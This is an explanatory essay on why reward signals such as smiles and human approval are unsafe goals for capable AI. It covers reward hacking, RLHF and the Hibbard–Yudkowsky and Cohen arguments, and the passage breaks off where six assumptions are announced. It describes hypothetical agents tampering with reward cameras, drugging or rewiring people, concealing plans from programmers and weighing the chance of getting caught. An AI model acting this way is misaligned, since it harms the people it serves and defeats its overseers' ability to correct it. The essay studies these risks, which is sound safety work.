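# Why smiles, approval and reward buttons are unsafe goals for a powerful AI

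## How does a reward signal work, and how can it come apart from what people want?

Reinforcement learning is a way of training machines by reward. The machine acts, receives a number that represents how well it did, called the reward signal, and adjusts itself to get higher numbers later. Engineers have used the method to make robots walk and programs play Go, and it is now a standard stage in training large AI models. The signal may come from a person pressing a button, from a sensor or from another program, but the people who set it up care about something else, such as a clean house or a correct answer. The state of the world that the signal should indicate is called its referent.

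According to an old argument in AI safety, a machine that learns this way may come to pursue the reward signal itself rather than what the signal stands for. Once powerful enough, it would secure the signal directly, by changing the people who give it or the equipment that carries it. Some versions of the argument concern superhuman machines and others concern faults that engineers meet in ordinary work, but the mechanism is the same in both.

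### The learning loop

A household robot might be rewarded for making people smile. A camera on the living-room wall films the residents' faces, software counts their smiles, and the robot receives the count as its reward. The residents want a robot that cooks, tidies and is pleasant to have around, but the manufacturer chose to reward smiles because it could measure them.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the cycle such a robot would go through. At each time step, the robot takes in an observation, such as an image of a kitchen full of dirty plates, and chooses an action. It chooses using a rule called a policy, which in modern systems is usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable parameters. The world changes in response, and the robot receives a reward, say 1 if the camera counted a smile during that minute and 0 if it did not. A learning algorithm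 then updates the parameters so that actions that tended to precede high reward become more likely.

Because nobody shows the robot the right action, it has to try things, including some that look unpromising, to find better ones. This search can turn up methods its trainers never thought of, which is much of the appeal. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning. They argue that the process behind AlphaGo's celebrated "Move 37", a stone placement that broke the conventions of Go, also finds loopholes in a badly chosen reward.

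A robot that counted only the next minute's reward would never cook, since the smiles come an hour later at the table. Reinforcement learning therefore usually maximises a discounted sum of future reward, called the return:

G(t) = r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) + γ³·r(t+3) + …

Here r(t) is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. The discount factor sets the horizon, which is how far ahead a system counts reward when it chooses an action. As a rule of thumb, the horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. A robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 has a horizon of two seconds. It would need a γ of about 0.999999 to look a day ahead at the same pace.

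The robot must act before it can see how the sum turns out, so many systems learn a forecast. The value function V(s) is the return a system can expect from situation s onward if it keeps to its current policy. A common rule corrects the forecast after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + η·[r + γ·V(s′) − V(s)]

The new situation is s′, and η is a small number that sets the speed of learning. The bracket is the difference between the old forecast and a slightly better informed one. Suppose the robot's forecast for a kitchen of dirty plates is 3. It washes the plates, nobody smiles (r = 0), and its forecast for a clean kitchen at dinner time is 5. With γ = 0.99, the better informed forecast is 4.95, and with η = 0.1, the forecast for the dirty kitchen rises from 3 to 3.195. Over many repetitions, work that nobody smiles at gains value from the smiles that tend to follow it. But the robot is forecasting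 only reward, and neither formula has a term for the plates or for how the residents feel.

### Where the reward comes from

The simplest source of reward is a person who watches the machine and presses a button when it does well. But Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* that learning systems can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and somebody would have to watch all of it.

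Engineers have built simple systems that take their reward from people's facial expressions. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) describes a robot that helped people summarise scientific documents. It presented a sentence, software classified the user's expression as dislike, neutral or like, and the robot received a reward of −1, 0 or 1. Another system, built around a small robot called Tega, used emotion-recognition software to calculate its reward, a weighted sum of how pleasant the person's expression was and how engaged the person seemed. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) is a case study of the same idea in TAMER, a framework for learning from a human trainer's reactions. None of these machines could do anything alarming in pursuit of its reward, but in 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training superintelligent machines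 on human smiles.

The third source is the one that matters most for current AI. Nobody knows how to write down, as a function of a robot's sensors, what counts as a clean table or a well-scrambled egg, though most people can recognise one. Christiano and colleagues used that fact. Their method runs three processes side by side:

1. The policy acts, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to earn more reward from a second neural network, the reward model.
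2. People see pairs of video clips of the behaviour, each a second or two long, and say which they prefer.
3. The reward model learns to predict those preferences.

The link between preferences and reward is a formula. If the reward model gives two clips total rewards of A and B, it predicts that a person will prefer the first with probability

exp(A) / (exp(A) + exp(B)).

Two options with equal total rewards each have a predicted 50% chance of being chosen, and an option whose total is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the model's rewards until these predictions fit people's choices. The predictions also allow for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the choice is obvious.

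This method required little human time. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, and feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions was enough for it to learn many Atari games and simulated robot tasks. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. People could give so little feedback because, for most of the training, the policy was rewarded by a model of their judgement. Christiano and colleagues recognised that a policy could exploit weaknesses in that model, and found that collecting new comparisons during training helped to prevent this.

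Their method grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which developers use to train language models. People compare answers instead of video clips, and a penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from its starting point. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants that are now used alongside it. In one, an AI judge replaces the human raters. In the other, an automatic checker gives the reward, for example by running tests on code or comparing a mathematical answer with the known one. The grader is whatever does the scoring, whether a person, a program or a model. A checker is usually more trustworthy than a human rater for the narrow thing it checks, but if it looks only at final answers, it gives the same score to a sound derivation and a lucky guess with made-up reasoning.

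### How the signal and the goal come apart

All these signals are proxies, measurable stand-ins for what people want that can fail to match it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task people have in mind, from the observed reward, which is the number that actually reaches the system and the one that training increases.

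*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) defines the danger precisely, using the example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose each clean room has a true value of 1, but the proxy assigns 1 to the attic and 0 to the other two. The proxy then ranks a clean attic (1) above a clean bedroom and kitchen together (0), although their true values are 1 and 2. In this example, a proxy is hackable exactly when it ranks some two sets of clean rooms in the opposite order to the true reward. This proxy rewards nothing bad, but it is hackable because it leaves out the value of the bedroom and kitchen.

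Reward hacking is behaviour that scores highly without doing what people intended. The standard examples involve cleaning robots. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a robot rewarded for seeing no mess shuts its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up messes creates more of them. Dharna and colleagues imagine a robot, rewarded for a lack of visible clutter, that stuffs things under tables and into the wrong cabinets. Language models can hack rewards too. If a reward model has come to associate length with quality, the language model learns to write long explanations. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats reward hacking as a daily practical problem for people who train such systems.

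Three kinds of failure matter for the larger argument, and the smile-camera robot could show any of them.

The robot might misread the signal. Suppose the software scores a drawn smile the same as a real one, and a child's drawings hang within view of the camera. The robot may learn to produce smile-shaped curves and cover the walls with them. It would have learned a different concept from the one its makers intended, without doing anything to the residents or the camera.

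A robot rewarded for smiles might also get its reward by deceiving, pressuring or altering the people who smile. The smiles would be real and the camera would work correctly. The robot might hide a broken vase so that nobody is upset, or pester the residents until they smile to be left alone. A more skilled robot with fewer limits could drug their coffee. Everitt and colleagues mention a similar hypothesis about current systems, that social media algorithms influence their users' emotions to generate more "likes".

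In reward tampering, the robot interferes with the equipment that measures its reward and leaves the residents alone. It edits the program that counts smiles, changes the stored count, or holds a photograph of a smiling face in front of the camera. In the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, the machine cannot change how its reward is computed, because that computation defines the task. But in a real house, the reward is computed by a camera and a computer that the robot can reach.

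If a robot is rewarded when a camera registers a smile, and it holds up a photograph of one, its behaviour alone may not show which failure has occurred. The robot might have mistaken photographs for smiles, or it might have learned to control what the camera registers. In a room without a camera, a robot with the first problem would keep putting up photographs, while a robot with the second would have no reason to. Better training examples could correct the first robot's concept of a smile, but they wouldn't remove the second robot's access to the lens.

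Working on the human and reward tampering are both ways of seizing the signal, which means gaining control over what sets the reward. Misreading doesn't seize the signal, because the robot leaves the source of its reward unchanged. All three count as reward hacking when they raise the score without giving people what they wanted. Reward hacking also includes plenty of behaviour that fits none of the three, as in the example of the clutter under the table.

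Terminology varies. Many authors call some or all of this seizing of the reward signal "wireheading", after experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, treat wireheading as the part of reward hacking in which a system manipulates the measurement itself. Everitt and colleagues count interference with human feedback as reward tampering, but it helps to separate the two, because a robot can deceive a person without altering any hardware or code. Wang and colleagues divide reward hacking into four ascending levels: exploiting surface features such as length and flattery, faking reasoning, exploiting a judge's blind spots, and interfering with the tests, logs and tools used for oversight. Reward tampering belongs to the highest level.

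### The argument in four premises

The case against smiles, approval and reward buttons as goals for a powerful AI can be put as follows.

1. The reward signal is only a sign of what people want.
2. A system that learns from the signal comes to value the signal itself. (To "value" something means no more than to choose actions by how much of it they will bring.)
3. A sufficiently capable system can seize the signal.
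4. Seizing the signal pays better than honest work, over the horizon on which the system counts reward.

If all four conditions hold, a sufficiently capable system will take control of the reward signal and do what people wanted only when that helps it control the signal.

The third and fourth premises together match what Everitt and colleagues call an instrumental goal, which a system has when it can cause an event that would raise its observed reward. Africa and Ting prove the fourth premise for a simple case. Suppose reward runs from 0 to 1, the system can always take an action that manipulates the measurement to make the reward 1, and honest work never earns more than some lower amount on average. Then manipulation is the better choice at every step, whatever the discount factor. If honest housework earns the robot 0.3 smiles a minute and a jammed counter reads 1, the robot gains at least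 0.7 by jamming the counter now rather than working for another minute.

That proof assumes the robot can manipulate the counter immediately and without giving up any reward. If it first had to spend an hour getting at the counter, with no smiles in the meantime, its best choice would depend on its horizon. The takeover would be worth γ⁶⁰/(1 − γ), against 0.3/(1 − γ) for honest work, so it would be the better choice only if γ were above about 0.98, a horizon of roughly 50 minutes. If the robot also risked getting caught, γ would have to be even higher.

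The dispute over smile-trained machines, covered next, bears on the first premise, as does the later question of whether measures of human well-being would make a safer reward. Three questions bear on the second premise: whether a system can learn from its experience that reward stands for something else, whether creatures that learn from reward come to want the reward itself, and whether today's AI models aim at what their graders reward. The relevant evidence for the third is whether systems trained on human approval learn to manipulate people, and whether any AI system has altered its own reward. The formal models address the fourth, since they are used to work out what a powerful system would do with a reward it could control. Designs meant to remove the incentive to seize the signal are attempts to make the second or fourth premise false.

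## What goes wrong if a machine is trained to want human smiles?

In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) expected machines much more intelligent than people within about a hundred years, and he did not think that laws could make them safe. The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov had imagined three such laws for robots, the first of which forbids them to injure a human being. Hibbard argued that every law is ambiguous and needs a judge to apply it, and he worried that a superintelligent machine might look for loopholes in the laws that governed it, as a lawyer would.

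He wanted to give machines emotions instead, meaning the values that reinforce what a machine learns. Engineers would first build fairly simple machines that learned to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as innate values, so that human happiness rewarded them and human unhappiness punished them. The reward signal would be the recogniser's output, which was meant to represent human happiness.

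"Smiles" is therefore shorthand for a broader proposal. Hibbard also wanted the machines to learn to predict future happiness and to treat those predictions as values. He suggested adding measures of health and wealth, and the AI researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton proposed a similar idea in 2025.

Hibbard saw some of the dangers. A machine that maximised average happiness might cause the deaths of unhappy people, so he modelled his machine on a mother who values each of her children and attends to the one who needs her most. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any values in their own interest. A year later, in *Emotions Versus Laws as the Keys to the Ethical Design of Intelligent Machines*, he wrote that the real threat from such machines was their power to manipulate society in ways people could never understand. He trusted the machines' love of human happiness to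 keep that power in check.

### Would a superintelligence mistake a smiley face for a smile?

In June 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), circulated a draft chapter on the risks of AI, which appeared in the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He quoted Hibbard's proposal as an example of technical failure, in which code runs as written but does not do what the programmer thinks it does. A neural network trained to distinguish smiling human faces from frowning ones might also count a tiny picture of a smiley face as a smile. A superintelligence with that network as its goal might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. Its makers would have no warning, because while it was weak it could get smiles only by pleasing people.

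In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than any human, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it. His *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by supposing a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human one. Richard Loosemore, in *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, considered Hibbard's reply the majority opinion among lay people and largely agreed with it.

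Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is different from classifying them as the trainer would. A trivial program can tell two photographs apart if a single pixel differs. But nothing in a photograph marks it as an example of a smile. A person with a particular concept in mind adds that label, and the machine has to guess the concept from the labels.

Yudkowsky (2006), in an email of 12 June, illustrated this with two small sets of data, which he revised for *Magical Categories* (2008), an essay about the dispute. In the later version, the machine learns from eleven labelled images. It then becomes superintelligent and meets eleven new ones, including nanofactories, which are machines that build things out of molecules. At least two rules fit everything it learned:

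| Images | Trainers' label | Rule 1: smiling human faces | Rule 2: anything smile-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 smiles | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| 4 frowns, 2 cats, a boat, a car | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| 1 new smile | None | Smile | Smile |
| 2 new frowns, 2 new cats, 2 galaxies, 2 nanofactories | None | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| 2 molecular smiley faces | None | Not a smile | Smile |

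The trainers want the first rule, but their labels fit the second equally well. More examples help only if the two rules would label them differently. In the 2006 version, the non-smile images showed dogs, cats, boats and a car, so the rule "any human face" would have fitted too. The frowns in the 2008 version exclude that rule, but they don't exclude one that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles, because the trainers have never seen such faces and might not think to include them as examples.

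The number of possible rules grows extremely fast with the size of the image. There are 8 possible images of three pixels, each black or white, and 2⁸ = 256 ways to sort them into smiles and non-smiles. If the trainers label five of the images, 2³ = 8 rules still fit. If they label seven, two rules remain, which classify the last image differently. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky made this calculation for black-and-white pictures 256 pixels on a side. There are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ such pictures, and the number of rules is 2 raised to that number. No training set could narrow those down to one. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to prefer some rules to others, determines which of the remaining rules it learns.

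Yudkowsky also told a story, which may not be true, about a US Army attempt to detect camouflaged tanks with a neural network. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, and trained the network on half of each. It then classified the other 100 photographs perfectly, but when the Pentagon ran its own tests, the network did no better than chance. The tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to detect the weather. The researchers' own test didn't reveal the problem because the photographs they had held back had the same flaw.

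In a note to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), a later version of the chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that he could find no first-hand report of the tank experiment. The philosopher Colin Allen, in a commentary printed with it, remembered hearing the story more than 25 years earlier and did not find it enlightening. He also complained that Yudkowsky went straight to a superhuman machine without explaining how engineers would build one. The story illustrates this kind of mistake whether or not it happened, but it isn't evidence of how often networks make such mistakes.

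The tank example does answer the objection that only a stupid machine would make this kind of mistake. Yudkowsky (2006) pointed out in an email of 6 June that a network the size of a galaxy could have learned to detect the weather from the same photographs. We call that result foolish because we know the researchers wanted a tank detector. If they had wanted a weather detector, a network that found the tanks would have looked just as foolish.

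Hibbard (2006) made a better argument than the charge of contradiction in his last email of the exchange. People also learn their concepts from limited examples, yet they agree well enough to understand one another, and almost everyone agrees that a molecular smiley face is not a human being. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would therefore learn to classify things as people do, as long as it was rewarded during that learning for agreeing with them.

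This is a good reply to the pixel calculation. The calculation proves that labels alone cannot determine which rule a machine learns, but it does not prove that machines usually learn a bad one. It applies equally to cats and cars, and people learn those concepts without trouble. But Hibbard's proviso matters, because if the machine needs a reward for agreeing with people, intelligence alone does not produce the agreement.

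*Magical Categories* also argues that some concepts are harder to pass on than others. People draw the boundary of a concept like "smile" partly according to what they want it for. Someone sorting paintings would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, but someone setting a goal for a superintelligence would not want a painted smile to count. New technology also creates cases that nobody had to consider when making the labels. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, a severely brain-damaged American woman on life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not teach a machine whether switching off her life support would be murder, because nobody in ancient Greece faced that question. Hibbard's appeal to consensus covers the molecular smiley face, but it helps less where people do not yet agree.

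### A perfect recogniser and a forced smile

Near the end of *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky grants, for the sake of argument, that the machine's concept of a smile covers exactly the expressions Hibbard would call smiles. He argues that the machine would make people smile by pleasing them while it was weak, but that once it was powerful enough, it "would rip off your face, wire it into a permanent smile" and start making copies of it.

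The machine that wires up human faces raises a separate objection. A machine that builds molecular smiley faces has misread the signal, which a more accurate recogniser would prevent. But a better recogniser would not stop a machine from acting on people by wiring up their faces, since a wired-up smile may be a real smile by any test of its shape.

A commenter on the essay added that weakness might not be the only reason such a machine behaved well in its early years. If it could foresee producing vast numbers of smiles in the future, the few it could produce now would hardly matter to it. Its main reason to please the programmers would be to keep their trust, and it might avoid disturbing behavior in front of them for the same reason.

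The objection also applies to machines trained to want happiness rather than smiles alone, which is what Hibbard proposed. His recogniser would also use voices and body language, and his machines would aim for happiness in the long run. A person with a wired-up face is presumably miserable, and a good recogniser would detect that. But Loosemore quotes a version from MIRI in which a superintelligence rewires people's brains so that they are happiest sitting quietly in jars, because this is easier than building a world that suits the brains they have. Any recogniser would classify these people as happy.

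Hibbard's safeguards do not stop the machine from altering people's brains to make them happier. Take three people whose happiness is 9, 8 and 1, for an average of 6. If the unhappy one dies and drops out of the count, the average rises to 8.5, which is the problem he saw in 2001. He later proposed still counting the dead, at the lowest possible value. If that value is 0, the death lowers the average to about 5.7, so the machine has a reason to keep the person alive. But if it can alter the person's brain to raise their happiness from 1 to 10, the average becomes 9, which makes alteration its best option.

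He also wanted powerful machines to give heavy weight to long-term happiness, so that they would not cause lasting misery for the sake of a moment's pleasure. That would rule out some crude tricks, but it would also make the machines plan further ahead, which makes slowly taking over the reward more worthwhile.

### Letting people define happiness

By the time of the 2006 exchange, Hibbard had changed his design and wanted Yudkowsky to criticise the new one. Hibbard (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning as a Context for Integrating AI Research*, no longer wanted a fixed recogniser, because machine intelligence would change the world and the recogniser would go out of date. He proposed two layers of learning:

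1. One set of processes would learn to recognise humans and their happiness. Its reward would be agreement from the people it currently recognised as human.
2. Another set would learn how to act in the world. Its reward would be human happiness, as defined by what the recognition processes had learned.

Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. In his email of 12 June, he replaced the molecular smiley faces with molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!", which the machine might count as human agreement. In *Magical Categories*, the machine mass-produces things it classifies as similar to programmers. It shows them hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make, and asks whether this is happiness, and they say yes.

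In Hibbard's design, people's agreement rewards only the recogniser, not the part of the machine that acts. But the acting part earns more when the recogniser becomes easier to satisfy. Suppose the recogniser gives a sedated person a score of 0.2. If the machine can persuade people, or alter them, so that they agree that sedation is happiness, the recogniser will learn to give the same person a score of 1. Every dose after that earns five times as much. Hibbard let people correct the definition of happiness to keep it accurate, but a machine that can influence people can influence the definition through them.

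The same difficulty arises if the machine has to check its plans with its programmers. Loosemore thought that such a check would be easy to build. The machine would propose to cover the universe in smiley faces, the programmers would say no, and it would drop the plan. Yudkowsky (2011), in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, had called a check of this kind an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine built to maximise its programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asked why a machine that must check its plans before acting would rewire its programmers without checking that plan first. In his view, Yudkowsky had assumed, without saying so, that the machine would put efficiency above everything else, including its own safety check.

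They were talking about different designs. If the machine needs permission for every action, then it needs permission to rewire the programmers, and Loosemore is right that it cannot skip asking. If the machine is built to maximise the programmers' satisfaction, rewiring them is an effective way to do that. Hibbard's machines were of this second kind, since he rewarded them for the happiness they produced. Even under a strict permission rule, the machine decides how to describe its plans. It could ask to build a medicine factory without mentioning how one of the medicines affects people's judgement.

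Hibbard eventually accepted that his idea had a fatal flaw. By 2008 he had replaced happiness with "long-term life satisfaction", which the machine would learn to recognise in people. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) wrote that an AI with this value would maximise its reward by modifying humans to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general point to the AI researchers Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, not to Yudkowsky, and referred readers to his new design. He still thought the claim about smiley faces was wrong, but called it moot now that he had admitted the true error.

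The error Hibbard admitted is very close to the one Yudkowsky had described four years earlier, when he imagined a machine with a perfect concept of a smile. In both cases the machine understands what it is supposed to bring about in people, but it changes the people themselves because that is easier. Hibbard never conceded that a superintelligence would misread a smile, so he and Yudkowsky still disagreed on that point. AI systems have since provided some evidence on it.

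### Does it help that today's models understand happiness?

Current language models can correctly interpret what people mean by happiness. If asked whether a galaxy covered in molecular smiley faces would be a happy place, they will answer no and give sensible reasons. They could easily sort Yudkowsky's second set of images as Hibbard wanted. If the misreading objection was a prediction that machines would have difficulty with this, the prediction was wrong.

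Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, made a more careful version of this case using OpenAI's GPT-4. He distinguished understanding human values from specifying them, which means having a function that people can use to find out how good or bad an outcome is. A machine might understand values perfectly but hide what it knows or lie about it. Barnett did not accuse Yudkowsky and his colleagues at MIRI of thinking that a superintelligence would fail to understand human values. He argued that they had expected specification to be hard as well, and that GPT-4 had come close to doing it, because people can describe an outcome to the model and get a judgement about as good as an ordinary person's. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, but he thought that specification, one of the two hard parts of the problem, had turned out to be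 easier than MIRI had said.

MIRI's usual answer comes from Rob Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care". Programmers have to give a machine its goals at the start, when nobody involved fully understands human values. The machine may later understand those values far better than the programmers did, but it keeps pursuing the goals it has. Telling it to adopt better goals once it is clever enough does not help, because the programmers would have to define "better" in code, and they would make their mistakes in that definition instead.

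Yudkowsky similarly replied to Barnett that he had never, since 1996, expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what a human would give a thumbs-up. He said he had always distinguished this from shaping the machine's preferences, which he thought much harder. His earlier writing mostly supports this account. In 2006 he agreed that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a smile, and denied only that it would sort them as Hibbard hoped. In *The Value Loading Problem*, Yudkowsky (2015) based the distinction on David Hume's observation that statements about what is do not imply statements about what ought to be. For any mind that prefers a happy civilisation to a universe of paperclips, one can imagine another with the same beliefs and the opposite preference.

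The same point counts against part of Loosemore's case. He argued that the doomsday scenarios depend on a machine that cannot doubt its own conclusions, even when its programmers tell it that something has gone wrong. In his view, a sensible machine would know that its reasoning is fallible and its concepts imprecise, and would treat their protest as evidence of a mistake. That is reasonable if the machine is trying to work out what its programmers meant. But a machine that values smiles for their own sake is not trying to do that, so it can believe everything the programmers tell it about their intentions and still choose the action that produces the most smiles.

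But Barnett has a point about the older texts. In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky described the real problem as communicating the boundaries of concepts such as "good", which no training data could fully mark out during the machine's childhood. Language models learned a good deal about those boundaries from ordinary human writing while still far from superintelligent. Bensinger's argument also assumes that a machine is given its goals before it gains understanding, but developers now work in the opposite order. Stephen McAleese, commenting on Barnett's essay, pointed out that the reward model used to train a language model can itself start as a pretrained language model, with everything that model has learned. By contrast, Hibbard's "relatively simple machines" would have started with a few labelled faces.

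The original scenario, in which a crude recogniser becomes the permanent goal of a superintelligence, no longer seems the likely way for things to go wrong. A weaker form of the misreading objection is harder to dismiss. A recogniser can be right about nearly every case people show it and still give its highest score to something absurd, and a system that maximises the score will search for those cases. Suppose one plan in 10,000 gets a mistaken top score. Someone who checks 100 plans at random has about a 1% chance of finding one. A machine that searches a million plans will find about 100 of them and, since they score highest, will choose one. Reward models already have faults of this sort. For example, when one gives long answers higher scores, the language model trained on it learns to write at length.

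Another commenter, Vojta Kovarik, thought that current models do care about people's preferences, but not robustly. He wanted to see whether this care would survive much stronger optimisation and generalise correctly, instead of turning into a drive to maximise human approval. Other commenters asked what evidence could show that a model predicts human preferences without sharing them. That is a fair question for both sides, but a model's answers to ethical questions cannot settle it, because a machine that cared only about its reward could give the same answers.

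The forced-smile objection still holds, because it never depended on the machine misunderstanding people. If anything, a better understanding makes the problem worse, since a machine that knows how moods and faces work is better able to control them. The objection would not apply to a machine whose goal is what people want, including their wish not to be drugged or rewired, rather than some sign that they have got it. The residents with the household robot would refuse a drug in their coffee if the robot asked first, but once they had drunk it, they would smile, approve of the robot and press its reward button.

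## Can a system learn from its experience that reward stands for something else?

The household robot would be much safer if it worked out from its rewards that its makers wanted contented residents, and that the smile count was only a sign of contentment. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that the robot's experience could never establish this. They consider an idealised agent (a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal) that has to learn its goal from what it observes. Such an agent may conclude that people wanted to bring about the reward itself, and no observation can refute that conclusion.

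### A box, a camera and two hypotheses

Their thought experiment starts with a magic box that displays how good the world is, as a number between 0 and 1. Nobody could build one, but imagining it removes the problem of finding a good measure, which took up much of the dispute over smiles. Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, described the rest of the setup in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A camera points at the box, a program reads the digits, and the agent receives the result as its reward. Nobody can give the agent a complete description of how the world works, so it has to learn which actions raise the number.

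After a while, the agent can explain its past rewards in at least two ways:

- **The world hypothesis:** reward equals the number on the box.
- **The signal hypothesis:** reward equals the number the camera sees.

Cohen calls these the distal and proximal models, because the box is further than the camera from the agent's own computations. The agent could form other hypotheses, such as one about the number sent down a wire after the program reads the digits, but two are enough for the argument. An agent that believed the world hypothesis would try to improve the world, since nothing else raises the number on the box. An agent that believed the signal hypothesis would care only about what was in front of the camera.

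The same two interpretations are possible with more realistic sources of reward. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter use the example of a keyboard in Oxford. An agent might think its reward depends on how satisfied its operators are, or on whatever number comes from the keyboard. The household robot could likewise think its reward depends on the residents' smiles or on the camera's count.

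Choosing a better measure would not help, since the box is right by definition. Africa and Ting also argue that interference with a measurement needs a different solution from a badly chosen measure. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming", a common name for reward hacking, because it suggests that people could have avoided the problem by specifying the reward more carefully.

### What past rewards can show

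*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) puts the distinction in symbols. When the world is in state s, a judge gives an inner reward u(s). A chess judge, for example, might give 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 otherwise. The agent never sees this number. It sees

r = d(u(s)),

where d stands for whatever happens to the number on its way to the agent. While nothing interferes, d leaves the number unchanged, so r = u(s) and every reward fits both hypotheses.

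Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, shows what the agent should make of such rewards:

P(signal | data) / P(world | data) = [P(data | signal) / P(data | world)] × [P(signal) / P(world)]

The last bracket holds the prior odds, the agent's odds before it sees any data. The bracket before it is a ratio that compares how well the two hypotheses predicted the data. Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 0.1 for the signal hypothesis and 0.9 for the world hypothesis, or odds of 1 to 9. Whenever the box displayed 0.6, the camera saw 0.6 and the agent received 0.6. Both hypotheses predicted this equally well, so the ratio is 1, and after a million such rewards the odds are still 1 to 9.

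Yudkowsky's labelled images posed a similar problem, since two rules fitted every label. His learner had only the images its trainers supplied, but this agent can create an example that distinguishes its two hypotheses. It can hold a piece of paper with a 1 on it between the box and the camera. If the box still displays 0.6, the world hypothesis predicts a reward of 0.6 and the signal hypothesis predicts 1.

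The agent will receive 1, because the equipment passes on what the camera records. If the agent allows for occasional faults, it might have given that result a probability of 0.99 under the signal hypothesis and 0.01 under the world hypothesis. The result is then 99 times as likely under the signal hypothesis, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into 11 to 1 in its favour. A second trial with the same result would raise them to 1,089 to 1.

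No experiment could do the same for the world hypothesis. Every reward and every correction from a person has to reach the agent through some physical channel, so some version of the signal hypothesis will fit whatever the agent observes.

The designers would say that the paper caused a false reading, and the agent might agree. It could believe that the number on the box is what matters to people and that the paper hides it. But if it chooses actions by the reward it expects to receive, this belief doesn't affect its choice, because it still expects to receive a 1 whenever the paper is up. The argument depends on the agent choosing actions this way as much as on Bayes' rule.

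### Why the agent would run the test

An agent that is 90% sure of the world hypothesis may still have reason to interfere with the camera. Suppose it has 1,000 steps left, honest work earns 0.6 a step, and holding up the paper earns 1 a step if the signal hypothesis is true. Suppose also the worst case for holding up the paper, that it earns nothing if the world hypothesis is true.

| Plan | Total if the world hypothesis is true (probability 0.9) | Total if the signal hypothesis is true (probability 0.1) | Expected total |
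|---|---|---|---|
| Work honestly throughout | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Hold up the paper throughout | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Test for one step, then act on the result | 599.4 | 1,000 | about 639.5 |

The agent would be foolish to commit fully to the signal hypothesis, but testing it is worthwhile. The agent can lose at most 0.6 by running the test, which is the honest reward for one step. It has a 10% chance of gaining an extra 0.4 on each of 1,000 steps, for an expected gain of about 0.1 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 40. The agent should run the test unless it gives the signal hypothesis a probability below about 0.0015, or 1 in 670.

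Whether the test is worthwhile depends heavily on the horizon. With only five steps left, the test would be worth 0.2 and the agent would do better to keep working. The test becomes worthwhile with about 14 steps left. In a later comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Cohen wrote that an agent might find the intended meaning of its reward quite a bit more plausible and still try wireheading "just in case", as long as the test required little sacrifice and the horizon was long.

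The table leaves out the risk of getting caught. If people would switch the agent off for good on noticing the test, then a chance of detection above about 6% would make honest work the better plan. Cohen replies in the essay *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* that anyone who objects that the test sacrifices a lot of reward has to show that no other test would sacrifice less, and that this is hard to show for a very capable agent with many possible actions. Such an agent might not have to tamper with anything. If the program that reads the digits once mistook a 0.1 for a 0.7, and the agent had another way of knowing what the box displayed, the mistake would serve as a test without the agent giving up any reward. Cohen makes a similar point about a machine that learns from statements people have labelled true or false. A single wrong label would refute the hypothesis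 that the labels mark what is true, but not the hypothesis that they mark what people believe.

### The six assumptions

Cohen and colleagues derive their conclusion from six assumptions about sufficiently advanced agents:

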